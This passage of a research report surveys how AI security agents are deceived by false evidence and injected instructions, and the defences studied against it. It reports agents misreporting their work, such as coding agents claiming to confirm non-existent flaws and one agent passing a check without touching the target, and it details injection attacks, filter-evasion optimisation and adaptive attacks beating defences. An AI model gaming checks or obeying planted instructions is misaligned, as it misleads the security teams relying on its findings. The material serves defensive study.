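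Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were low-quality AI text, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four members of the security team worked on each report, and each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it. That is at least 1.5 hours of work per report. With one genuine flaw in every 20 reports, the team would spend at least 30 hours for each flaw it confirmed.

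AI was not the only cause, since most of the incorrect reports were not obviously AI-written. The figures also come from one project and predate the current models, which find many more real flaws. But the burden was heavy enough that curl announced in January 2026 that it would stop paying for reports.

A false report can mislead a security agent just as planted evidence can, even if its author didn't mean to deceive anyone. A testing agent may use up its budget trying to reproduce the reported flaw, and a SOC agent may recommend switching off a safe service. Agents can also produce false reports, as ARTEX did with planted secrets. If someone published one, other agents could find and repeat its claim.

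### Injected instructions on the live web

False information is hard to count because someone has to know the truth first. Injected instructions are easier to find because many use similar phrases. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 such phrases. They then reviewed the matches to exclude articles and tutorials that only discussed prompt injection.

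They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages would have less than a 1% chance of encountering an injection. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table groups these by the action requested, and some belong to more than one category.

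| Aim | Injections | Main types of agent targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | Data collectors, search, customer support, agents that carry out tasks |
| Stop it from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Data collectors, search |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | Data collectors, search, agents that carry out tasks |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | All types |
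| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | Search, customer support, recruitment |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | Customer support, agents that carry out tasks |

None of the types the researchers identified was a security agent. Many of the injections came from website owners who objected to AI companies collecting their text, not from criminals. Only 157 were meant to make an agent run a destructive command or do something similar.

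A testing agent could still come across injections meant for others. Almost half of the injections in the web archive were in server headers, which people rarely see but testing agents routinely read to identify a server's software. Such an agent may therefore encounter injections more often than an assistant that reads only the visible page.

Most injections would probably fail. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had reduced the page to plain text, because this removed the signs that the instruction had been hidden. It was 0.2% when the models received the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those trials produced no usable answer because the response was too long. The models had no tools, so the experiment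 does not show what an agent with a command line would have done.

The count is a lower bound because it misses injections that use unusual wording or are in most languages other than English. The archive also doesn't record injections that a website shows only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

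Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes some of the more harmful attempts, including instructions to delete data, make payments and recommend a phishing site. In one case, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained hidden text claiming that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The scammer apparently wanted an AI reviewer to let it through, much as an intruder might put a false note of approval in a log. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real advertising system.

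The low rate of injections on ordinary websites offers little reassurance about hostile servers. A hostile server's owner may expect an agent and write text for it, as in Mantis. Hades and macOS.Gaslight also appear to have been written with AI analysts in mind. The survey also counted only instructions, and even a complete count would miss fake exploits and false advisories, which contain none.

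## How can an agent verify its sources?

When an agent finds the same claim in a log, a knowledge base and a threat report, all three may have copied it from one unknown author. The agent can check for this by tracing each copy back to its origin. It can also look for evidence that an intruder could not have produced, such as a record from a machine the intruder can't access.

### Five questions about one record

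In the earlier example of the online shop, the log entry for a hostile request included the intruder's false claim that the security team had approved the request. *When Binaries Talk Back*, a July 2026 study of AI-assisted malware analysis by Igor Santos-Grueiro, separates five properties that a record can have. The table applies them to that log entry.

| Question | Answer for this log entry |
|---|---|
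| Did the software extract the item correctly? | Yes, it copied the visitor's text exactly |
| Which tool recorded it? | The company's own web server |
| Who chose its content? | The server supplied the time; the visitor chose the requested page and the user agent |
| May it direct an action? | No, only the agent's operator may do that |
| What claim can it support? | Somebody sent this request, but not that anybody approved it |

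An agent makes a mistake when it uses the answer to one question to answer another. For example, it may believe a note about approval because it trusts the web server that delivered it, even though the server only copied the note.

A signed log can still contain false claims, because the server also records and signs text that visitors send. The logging software uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. This confirms only that the server recorded the visitor's text, not that the text is true. Signing is still useful because an intruder who breaks in later can't rewrite old entries unnoticed, although an intruder who steals the key can sign new false ones.

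An agent needs to check whether a source supports its conclusion, even when the source is accurate. *LODESTONE* (2026), which presents a tool for investigating attacks, gives the example of a system log that records a program writing to a file called Address.txt. The log does not record what the program wrote, so it can't show by itself that the file contained a Bitcoin address.

### Three tools and one planted string

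Malware analysts often run several tools on the same file. If the malware's author has planted a string that names some ability, such as stealing passwords, one tool will list the string, a decompiler will show it in the code and a third tool may copy it into a summary. All three tools have worked correctly and their results appear to agree, but the results all come from the one string the author planted.

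Santos-Grueiro tested this with RARE-Bench, a set of small, harmless programs in clean and misleading versions. The misleading versions behave like the clean ones but contain content that suggests a false conclusion. A defence called RARE-Guard assigns an identifier to every item that a tool extracts and records where in the program the item came from. The model cites these identifiers in its draft report but can't see or change the record of origins. Ordinary software then marks each claim as validated only if it has enough support.

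The study compared two rules on identical drafts. Support Gate checks that each claim cites enough evidence of the right kind. Provenance Gate does the same, but first combines all cited items that share an origin into one.

The main experiment used 20 programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Another experiment used 16 new programs and the real output of three analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. The supported claims in the last column come from separate cases with genuine evidence.

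| Reports | False claims validated when counting every view | False claims validated when grouping by origin | Supported claims validated under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 23/40 | 0/40 | 40/40 |
| Three tools combined | 32/32 | 0/32 | 32/32 |
| One tool at a time | 0/48 | 0/48 | 30/48 |

To confirm that the record of origins made the difference, Santos-Grueiro replaced it with a false one in which every item had its own origin. Provenance Gate then made the same decisions as Support Gate in all 384 cases.

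In half of the combined reports, the three items came from the same location in the program. In the other half, they came from different locations but shared an earlier source. A rule that compared only the locations still validated all 16 false claims in this second group, so the software had to trace each item back through every recorded step.

No report based on a single tool validated the false claim, but using only one tool would be a poor solution. The software validated only five of 16 supported claims with angr alone, compared with all 16 with Ghidra alone. Combining tools helps an analyst find evidence, provided that the system records where each piece came from.

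The test's design made the two zeros for grouping easy to achieve. Santos-Grueiro built the programs and knew the origin of every item, and all the evidence for each false claim came from a single source. Once the software combined that evidence into one item, the claim was unlikely to pass. The more informative results are that drafts often cited one planted string as several pieces of evidence, and that grouping did not reject any supported claim.

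Some errors did not come from shared origins. Both rules validated the false claim in six of 32 combined reports on clean programs, and in four of 32 on programs with harmless added content. The models also repeated the false claim in a free-text part of the report in all 32 misleading cases, even though Provenance Gate had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this repetition by having software write the final report from only the approved claims.

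### A separate check on actions

RARE-Guard has a separate check for planted instructions, because grouping evidence does not stop an agent from obeying them. In the main experiment, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases when the program's text was mixed with the rest of their input, and in none of the 40 clean cases. Marking the text as data reduced this to 15 cases. Tool Authorization, which compares each proposed action with what the analyst has allowed, refused all 15. It also permitted the matching action in all 40 cases where the analyst had requested it, although the models completed the task correctly in only eight of them.

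The experiment with real tools could not test whether this check would stop an attack. The planted instruction reached the models in 32 sessions, but they never proposed the unsafe action that the check was meant to refuse.

An earlier exploratory part of the study, with 11,520 model calls, also found a weaker effect. Without defences, the misleading versions raised acceptance of planted conclusions by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 9.6). The high rates in the later experiments therefore show what can happen in cases designed to test these checks, not how often analysts would encounter the problem.

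Real malware would be harder for RARE-Guard to handle, because the test programs were synthetic and the agents did short, fixed tasks. A malware author could plant several different strings, and RARE-Guard would treat them as separate evidence if its records did not connect them. The main protection would then be the rule that text alone cannot prove what a program does.

### How much is each report worth?

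The effect of counting one source several times can be calculated. Suppose an agent wants to know whether an intruder has taken over a certain machine. The strength of a report that says so is its likelihood ratio,

L = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

If the agent would receive the report 50% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, L is 5. For independent reports, the agent multiplies its initial odds by each ratio:

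final odds = initial odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

An initial probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With three independent reports that each favour the claim 5 to 1, the odds become 125 to 9, and the probability is

125 / (125 + 9) ≈ 93%.

If the agent instead sees one report three times, it should count the ratio only once. The odds are then 5 to 9, and the probability is

5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%.

If an attacker can produce the report whether or not the claim is true, the agent is equally likely to see it in both cases. The likelihood ratio L is then 1, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 10%, however many copies of the report the agent finds.

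Even a moderate chance of forgery removes most of a report's value as evidence. Suppose that when a claim is false and no report would otherwise appear, an attacker forges one a third of the time. The chance of seeing a report when the claim is false then rises from 10% to 40%, and the likelihood ratio L falls from 5 to 1.25. A single report now raises the probability that the claim is true only from 10% to about 12%.

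Many real sources are partly dependent, such as two detection products that use the same list of hostile addresses. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) illustrates this with a standard formula. If every pair of n reports has correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.5. This is a rough guide that can't replace the calculation above, and a security team seldom knows the correlation.

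### Recording where a claim came from

An agent can avoid double counting if its software records the source of everything it reads. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a formal rule for comparing two items, u and v. The software traces each item back to its original sources, which form the sets R_u and R_v. It treats the items as independent only if both sets contain at least one source and

R_u ∩ R_v = ∅,

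which means that they have no source in common. A false advisory, a summary of it in the company's knowledge base and a report based on that summary would all lead back to the same web page.

*LaunderBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, distinguishes two ways a shared source can stay hidden. In the simpler case, every page cites the same original. In the other, two chains of pages seem unrelated but lead back to the same original, so an agent that checks only the nearest citation will miss the connection.

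The rule also fails when a page copies a claim without citing its source. The records then list two separate sources, although one depends on the other. An agent can look for shared wording or identical mistakes, but finding no connection does not prove that the sources are independent.

Ordinary software can record which page it fetched and when, so the model should not keep these records itself. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model named the sentences that supported its answers. A citation counted as verifiable if the same model gave the same answer after reading only those sentences. About half of the citations failed this test.

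Where the software stores this information also matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models gave a message more or less weight depending on its stated source, even when nothing confirmed that source. An attacker who controls the text can therefore add a respected name to give it more weight. Keeping the source information outside the text prevents this, but every tool has to pass it on. Once a tool has turned its results into plain text without identifiers, later software can't reliably recover their origins.

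### Requests that should fail

Provenance records show who supplied an item but not whether it is true. A testing agent can check some claims by sending a control request that should fail if the agent has understood the target correctly. For example, if a server accepts a password the agent found, the agent can try a nonsense password. If that also works, the first login doesn't show that the password is correct. ARTEX encountered a similar sign when one endpoint returned the same secret for every request.

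Ordinary software can check the flaws an agent reports, even subtle ones. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes the checks used at XBOW, a company that develops testing agents. When an agent reports an SQL injection, the software asks it for two requests, one that should delay the database by one second and another that should delay it by five. The software sends both itself and measures the difference, because a single slow reply could have other causes. To check another type of flaw, it first sends a normal request ten times and ignores pages whose content varies anyway.

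Control requests expose carelessly built decoys, but a decoy that rejects wrong passwords, or actually waits five seconds when asked, will pass. Each request uses a small amount of the agent's resources, and a failed login may trigger an alarm.

A target can also return false failures to hide a real flaw. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a practice web shop with five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A program between the agent and the shop changed certain replies after the shop had carried out the request. The researchers ran 225 pairs of tests, each pair with one test using true replies and one using false replies, and counted how often the agent reported the flaw with sound evidence.

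| Flaw | Replies that the program falsified | Reported with true replies | Reported with false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | All that matched known attack patterns | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Login token that reveals a scrambled password | The first | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Shopping basket that other users can read | The first two | 45.3% | 40.0% |

Repeating a request could reveal the truth about the last two flaws, because the false replies stopped after one or two attempts. For the SQL injection, every repeat of a recognised attack gave the same false result. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than with true replies and repeated themselves more often, but this did not help. In 19 of the 75 runs they tried a different approach, which also failed. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help either.

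An attack written in a different encoding could still have proved the SQL injection, because the filter did not recognise it. A stronger agent, or one allowed more than 40 tool calls, might have found that attack. But the result shows that an agent can't treat repeated attempts as verification. A report that the agent tried 50 variants and found nothing is weak evidence of safety if the same filter handled all 50.

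### Repeating an exploit with a fresh value

If the target's owner cooperates, they can provide much stronger proof that an exploit worked by placing a random string, called a canary, where only a successful attacker could read it. Unlike a canary credential, the string does not need to raise an alarm. An agent that returns it has almost certainly broken in, because nobody could guess it. The owner can then change the string and repeat the exploit to rule out that the agent copied an old result.

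*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of hacking tests for AI systems, verifies SQL injection by requiring the exploit to read a random string from the database. It also checks which part of the application the agent attacked, so the agent gets no credit for finding a different flaw of the same type.

The agent must not be able to find the string anywhere else. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the company's test system receives only the string's location and hash, a kind of fingerprint from which the system can't recover the string. The system hashes whatever an agent returns and compares the result with the hash it received.

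This check would also expose many decoys. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, an agent diverted to the copy of the application would have returned the wrong value. The planted secrets that ARTEX reported would have failed the check too. The owner would still have to investigate a wrong value, because the real application might have the same flaw.

Without the owner's help, the checks are easier to cheat. To prove one type of flaw, an agent had to make the target's web page run a script in a visitor's browser. Dolan-Gavitt found that an agent instead submitted an address that made the checking browser run the script without involving the target. In another case, an agent mistyped a command, read the password file on its own machine and mistook it for the target's.

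False positives matter because real flaws are rare among the places an agent examines. Dolan-Gavitt compares this to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Only about 1% of the people who test positive have the disease, because errors among the many healthy people outnumber the true cases. A testing agent that checks thousands of pages with a similar error rate would also produce mostly false findings.

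Canaries work best for flaws that expose secret information, and can miss those that let an attacker delete data or break a business rule. They can also flag intended behaviour as a flaw. Some home storage devices, for example, are designed to let their users read every file. By 2025, XBOW had used its checks to find and report 174 vulnerabilities in publicly available software, but a person still had to judge whether the behaviour was intended.

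### Asking a second agent to reproduce a finding

A second agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning can also check the finding. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for software flaws. One agent checks the facts in a report, another writes a test that should trigger the flaw, and a third runs the test again in a fresh environment. The third agent's instructions tell it to trust its own results over the evidence it was given.

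The researchers compared AnyPoC with the ordinary coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 96 genuine and 96 false reports about programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent had to produce a working test or reject the report.

| System | False reports rejected | Genuine reports with a working test | Genuine reports rejected | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4/96 | 43/96 | 2/96 | $2.42 |
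| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 82/96 | 62/96 | 28/96 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 14/96 | 47/96 | 9/96 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92/96 | 61/96 | 33/96 | $2.61 |

When a reported flaw did not exist, the ordinary agents almost always claimed to have confirmed it. Some wrote a separate program that imitated the flaw and never ran the software in question. AnyPoC rejected most of the false reports, but it cost about twice as much and also rejected about three in ten of the genuine ones. Running Claude Code twice would have cost nearly the same as AnyPoC, but it produced working tests for only 56 genuine reports and did not reject most of the false ones.

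The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected in earlier work. The difference is still large for the other 48, which came from the projects' own users. AnyPoC rejected 40 of them with Claude Code and 47 with Codex, while the ordinary agents rejected three and eight, respectively. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may be more honest about failed tests.

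Reproduction can also succeed for the wrong reason. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a similar tool for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Experts agreed that about 98% of the flaws it confirmed were real. But an exploit can occasionally pass by changing the program it is meant to attack, for example by redefining an important function. In *ProtoArena* (2026), another test of hacking agents, a model reviews the evidence but can't approve an exploit that failed the measured test.

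In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the software and the environment. A second agent that tests a hostile live server may receive the same false replies as the first, so its agreement would add little evidence. To get independent evidence, it should run the same software on a machine that the target's owner does not control. This is possible for open-source programs, but often impossible for a client's own application unless the client supplies a copy.

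### Sensors that the intruder cannot write to

An agent investigating a compromised machine can check its findings against records kept outside that machine. If an intruder has deleted the machine's log of network connections, a router may still have a record of them. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends corroboration across trust boundaries, since records from the same infrastructure can fail together. Two logs on one server are poor corroboration if the same administrator account can change both.

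Without such a source, models tend to count how many tools agree. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small open models the verdicts of four attack detectors on recorded network traffic. With one corrupted detector, the models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because they gave no verdict. With three detectors corrupted in the same way, accuracy was at most 13%. When the models accepted a false verdict, 95% of their explanations mentioned how many tools agreed.

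Zhang then added a check that compared the raw traffic with known examples of each attack. The corrupted detectors could not influence this check. With three of them corrupted, the models now reached 84% to 88%. The models were instructed that agreement between tools is not proof. In a pilot test, Zhang had also shown them a combined probability calculated from the detectors' verdicts, and they followed the corrupted majority almost every time. The combined figure looked like additional evidence but contained no new information.

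The independent check was right in every case when used alone, so most of the system's accuracy came from it. The traffic also came from a 2017 laboratory dataset on which detectors do unusually well. When Zhang put errors into the check's reference examples, the system followed those errors even when all four detectors were correct. An intruder could also disguise the traffic itself, which would mislead both the detectors and the check. A security team therefore has to measure the check's reliability and protect it as carefully as the detectors it is meant to correct.

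*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses outside records to reconstruct intrusions from incomplete logs. A model suggests what may have happened in a gap. Ordinary software then searches a source that the intruder has not altered for a matching record, such as one with the same network addresses and ports at about the same time. If there is none, the system scores how plausible the step is, and it stops and reports insufficient evidence when the reconstruction would require too much guesswork.

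The researchers simulated 40 intrusions in which the attackers hid 30% of the relevant records. An ordinary agent with the same search tools included at least one impossible step, such as a program running before it existed, in 61.5% of its reconstructed attack paths. The share was 6.4% for HunterAgent, which uses software to check the model's suggestions, and 28.6% when a model checked its own suggestions instead. These tests used GPT-4o, so current models might make fewer such errors on their own.

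The additional sources cost money to collect and store, and they have to be in place before the intrusion. They also leave out much of what a local log contains. A router's record can show that a machine sent two gigabytes to an unknown address, but not which files it sent or which program sent them.

### Comparing with a trusted inventory

An agent can settle claims about the organisation itself by checking the organisation's own records. If a log entry mentions an approved security test, the agent can look for the approval in the system where the security team records its tests. If a new machine appears on the network, the agent can check whether anybody ordered or installed it.

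The agent has to use a staff-maintained list of what should exist, not one compiled by a discovery tool. It also has to look up the entry itself rather than follow a link in the intruder's text, because the link may lead to a convincing false record.

Such lists are often out of date, and keeping them current takes staff time. A legitimate server that somebody forgot to register looks the same as an intruder's machine, so a missing entry is a reason to ask the responsible team, not proof of an attack. A match doesn't rule out an attack either, because an intruder may have taken over a registered machine or may be attacking during a genuine test that the security team approved.

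### When the intruder controls every sensor

None of these checks works if the intruder can write to every source the agent can reach. The agent is then about as likely to see the same reports whether their claims are true or false (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it learns almost nothing from reading them.

An agent can notice missing records more easily than false ones. On another dataset, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues deleted 70% of the records, and HunterAgent stopped for lack of evidence in 95.7% of investigations. It found only 27% of the attack's steps, but 84% of the steps it reported were correct. In a different test, the intruder added forged network records that matched false steps. The share of correct steps fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, but the share of investigations in which HunterAgent stopped rose only from 15.3% to 17.1%, because the forged records seemed to confirm the false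 steps.

This test still left some genuine records to contradict the false ones. If an intruder forged a complete and consistent set, an agent that relies on contradictions would find none and would not stop. The security team therefore has to work out in advance which sources an intruder could alter from each type of machine or account, and tell the agent when too few other sources remain.

In such a case, the agent should conclude that the available evidence can't settle the question. A person can then look for evidence the agent couldn't access, such as the network provider's records or an old backup. Another option is a recorder that runs outside a virtual machine and monitors what happens inside it. The HunterAgent researchers used one to establish what had happened in their 40 simulated intrusions, but they had installed it before the attacks began.

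## Do better models and input filters stop the manipulation?

Checking claims against other sources takes time, and sometimes there is no other source. Developers therefore also try to stop manipulation earlier, by training models to ignore instructions in tool results or by scanning text before the model reads it. Neither measure helps much against false evidence. Planted instructions now fail far more often than in 2024, but attackers who can keep trying still get some through.

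### How training and filters work

To train a model against indirect prompt injection, a developer creates many tasks in which a tool returns text with a planted instruction. For example, the user asks for a summary of a log, and one entry contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger. The developer gives the model a high score for finishing the summary and a low score for sending the file. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Another model can look for planted instructions that still work, and the developer can add those to the next round of training.

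Training makes models less likely to obey instructions planted in what they read, but does not rule it out. It works best on attacks that resemble the training examples. An order to send a file away is easier to recognise as an attack when the user asked for a summary, because it clearly conflicts with that request. The documentation in the Friendly Fire attack was harder to recognise because it recommended a security check to an agent whose task was to check security.

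An input filter is separate software that scans text for injected instructions. The simplest filters search for fixed patterns. Others use a trained classifier, in which a language model converts the text into a list of numbers and a smaller network converts these into a probability that the text is hostile. The operator chooses the probability at which the filter blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

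### What the developers' tests show

AI companies publish prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection, and so does Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figures below are for slightly older models, so they do not show how well Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026, would perform.

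The table gives results that Anthropic published in June and July. The Decoder reported the first two rows, and the agency Digital Applied (2026) reported the third. Each row is a different test, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| General injection test by the security company Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Fable 5: 2.8%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
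| Agents that use a web browser | 129 scenarios | Opus 5: 0% |
| Coding agents | Attacker adapts, with 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: 2.09%; Fable 5: 0.41% |

The meaning of the last figure depends on what was counted. If the attacker broke 0.41% of the scenarios within 200 attempts, Fable 5 was very hard to attack. If 0.41% of single attempts succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

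Results for an older model show how much the number of attempts matters. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

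The measured rates are lower, probably because the attempts were not independent.

The agent's environment also affects how often manipulation succeeds. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The later Opus 4.8 did worse in the coding test in the table, perhaps because that test used a stronger attacker.

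TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when attacked indirectly through tools and outside content. Security agents mostly face indirect attacks.

Two outside tests of Google's Gemini 4 suggest that a low score can partly reflect weak attacks. PromptArmor, a security vendor, describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Another version, Gemini 4 Argon, failed against many of the adaptive attacks in the agent-swarm tests.

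People can also find attacks that a benchmark misses. Gray Swan ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and the US, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

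A security team may also get answers from a different model than the one it chose. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, which Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 had the highest attack success rate of the four models in the Gray Swan test. An attacker might be able to cause the switch, since planted text about weapons has already triggered refusals. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer restrictions on security work.

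### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A weak defence can look strong in such a test because the attacks don't change in response to it, as a real attacker's would.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including trained detectors, warnings in the prompt and additional training of the model. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%. The agents ran on small open models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against current commercial models.

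In a broader study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. They searched for attacks using the models' internal calculations, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The original studies of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

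*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) examined how well software can find such attacks on agents. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team messages. Each of the 80 test cases combined a user's task with an action the attacker wanted. Software then checked whether the agent had taken that action, such as sending a certain email.

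The attacker's software looks for the planted text a that maximises

P(y | C(f, a)).

Here f is the part of the agent's input that the attacker cannot change, C inserts the planted text into it, and y is the response the attacker wants.

Hofer and colleagues compared two ways of searching for effective injections. GCG uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to the planted text make the response the attacker wants more likely. It usually surrounds the attacker's order with nonsense. TAP needs only the agent's visible responses, and it produces text that reads like an ordinary message. One model writes several injections, another scores the agent's reaction to each from 1 to 10, and the search continues with variations of the promising ones.

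TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and the researchers report a 30% chance of at least one success in four attempts. They probably calculated these two figures differently, because a 5% success rate per attempt can't give more than a 20% chance over four attempts.

Injections developed on the small open models did not work on GPT-5. This limits what an attacker can prepare with few resources, although other attacks, such as Friendly Fire, transferred between models.

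The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's exact task. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on several tasks also worked on other tasks. This would help a malware author, who doesn't know what question an analyst will ask about the file. Stronger models also wrote more effective injections, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Some safety-trained models, however, refused to write injections.

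### Filtering text hidden in programs

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two filters on the kind of attack described earlier, in which text stored in a program imitates part of an AI agent's conversation. One was a pattern search for text inside angle brackets, because the imitation used bracketed markers for the speakers' turns. The other was a classifier that combined Qwen3-1.7B, a very small language model, with a network trained on harmless and hostile examples.

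In the table, precision is the share of flagged texts that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile texts that the filter flags.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 100% | 60% |
| Trained classifier | 83% | 100% |

The test was probably very small, because these figures and the paper's accuracy rates fit a set of 41 texts, five of them hostile. If so, the pattern search missed two hostile texts, and the classifier wrongly flagged one of the 36 harmless ones.

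The pattern search was easy to avoid. When the researchers switched to a different kind of bracket in 20 hostile programs, the search flagged none of them. The attack still deceived Qwen3-8B in eight cases, down from 20 with the original brackets, and GPT-OSS-120B in ten, down from 13.

The classifier flagged all 20 programs with either kind of bracket when it read the list of text stored in each file. It did worse on the decompiled code, flagging 15 of 24 hostile functions with the original brackets and 17 with the changed ones. Hostile text can appear in the decompiled code without appearing in the list. When the researchers hid the text from the list, their software found a working attack for 18 of the 20 programs.

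They then optimised the attack against the classifier itself. Their software scored each candidate text by

log(1 − P(hostile)) + λ log P(desired answer).

The first term rewards text that the classifier rates as harmless, the second rewards text that deceives the agent, and λ sets the balance between them. When the classifier read decompiled code, the search found text that passed the filter and deceived the agent for 13 of the 20 programs.

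Crawford and McClure also report 20 successes out of 20 when the classifier read only the list of stored text. This result is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper they report two failures among 16 of these programs, and in describing their method they write that no tested value of λ got past the classifier. The 13 successes on decompiled code are enough to show that the classifier is not a reliable barrier.

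All the harmless examples came from collections of basic C programs, which rarely contain text in angle brackets. Real software often contains such text, for example when it stores a web page, and the pattern search would flag that software even if it had nothing to do with AI.

The classifier would also produce mostly false alarms where attacks are rare. Suppose it flags every hostile text and one in 36 harmless texts, and one text in 1,000 is hostile. The share of flagged texts that are hostile is then

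0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 1/36) ≈ 3.5%.

One false alarm is too few to estimate the real rate, but the calculation shows why the 83% precision in this test would not hold in a company's daily work.

### When a filter removes the evidence

False alarms are a particular problem in security work because genuine evidence often looks like an attack on the agent. Malicious programs contain commands, advisories include exploit code, and repair instructions list commands to run. A filter for an office assistant can discard a document with hidden commands without losing much useful information, but those commands may be the main thing a malware analyst needs to see.

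A filter that deletes notes to AI agents from logs hides an intruder's attempt to influence the investigation. That attempt is strong evidence of hostility, since ordinary visitors have little reason to address a company's security agent. If the filter deletes the whole log entry containing the note, the agent also loses any record of an attack in that entry.

Stopping the analysis can be as harmful as deleting text. If the pattern search finds a match, the system that Crawford and McClure describe halts before it sends anything to the model. This protects the agent, but a malware author could include matching text to prevent AI analysis, just as Hades's author apparently tried to provoke a refusal.

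Neutral labels like those in AIOpsShield could preserve some of this evidence. For example, a filter could label the user-agent field as containing an apparent instruction to an AI system, which the agent could treat as a warning sign. But a filter can't label an instruction it doesn't detect, and the filters in the LogJack tests detected almost none of the planted commands.

### Why false evidence still gets through

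Resisting an instruction is simpler than judging a claim. A developer can train an agent to ignore every instruction in a log, because it should not follow any of them, whoever wrote them. But the agent has to draw conclusions from the log's factual claims to investigate an intrusion, so it cannot ignore all of those.

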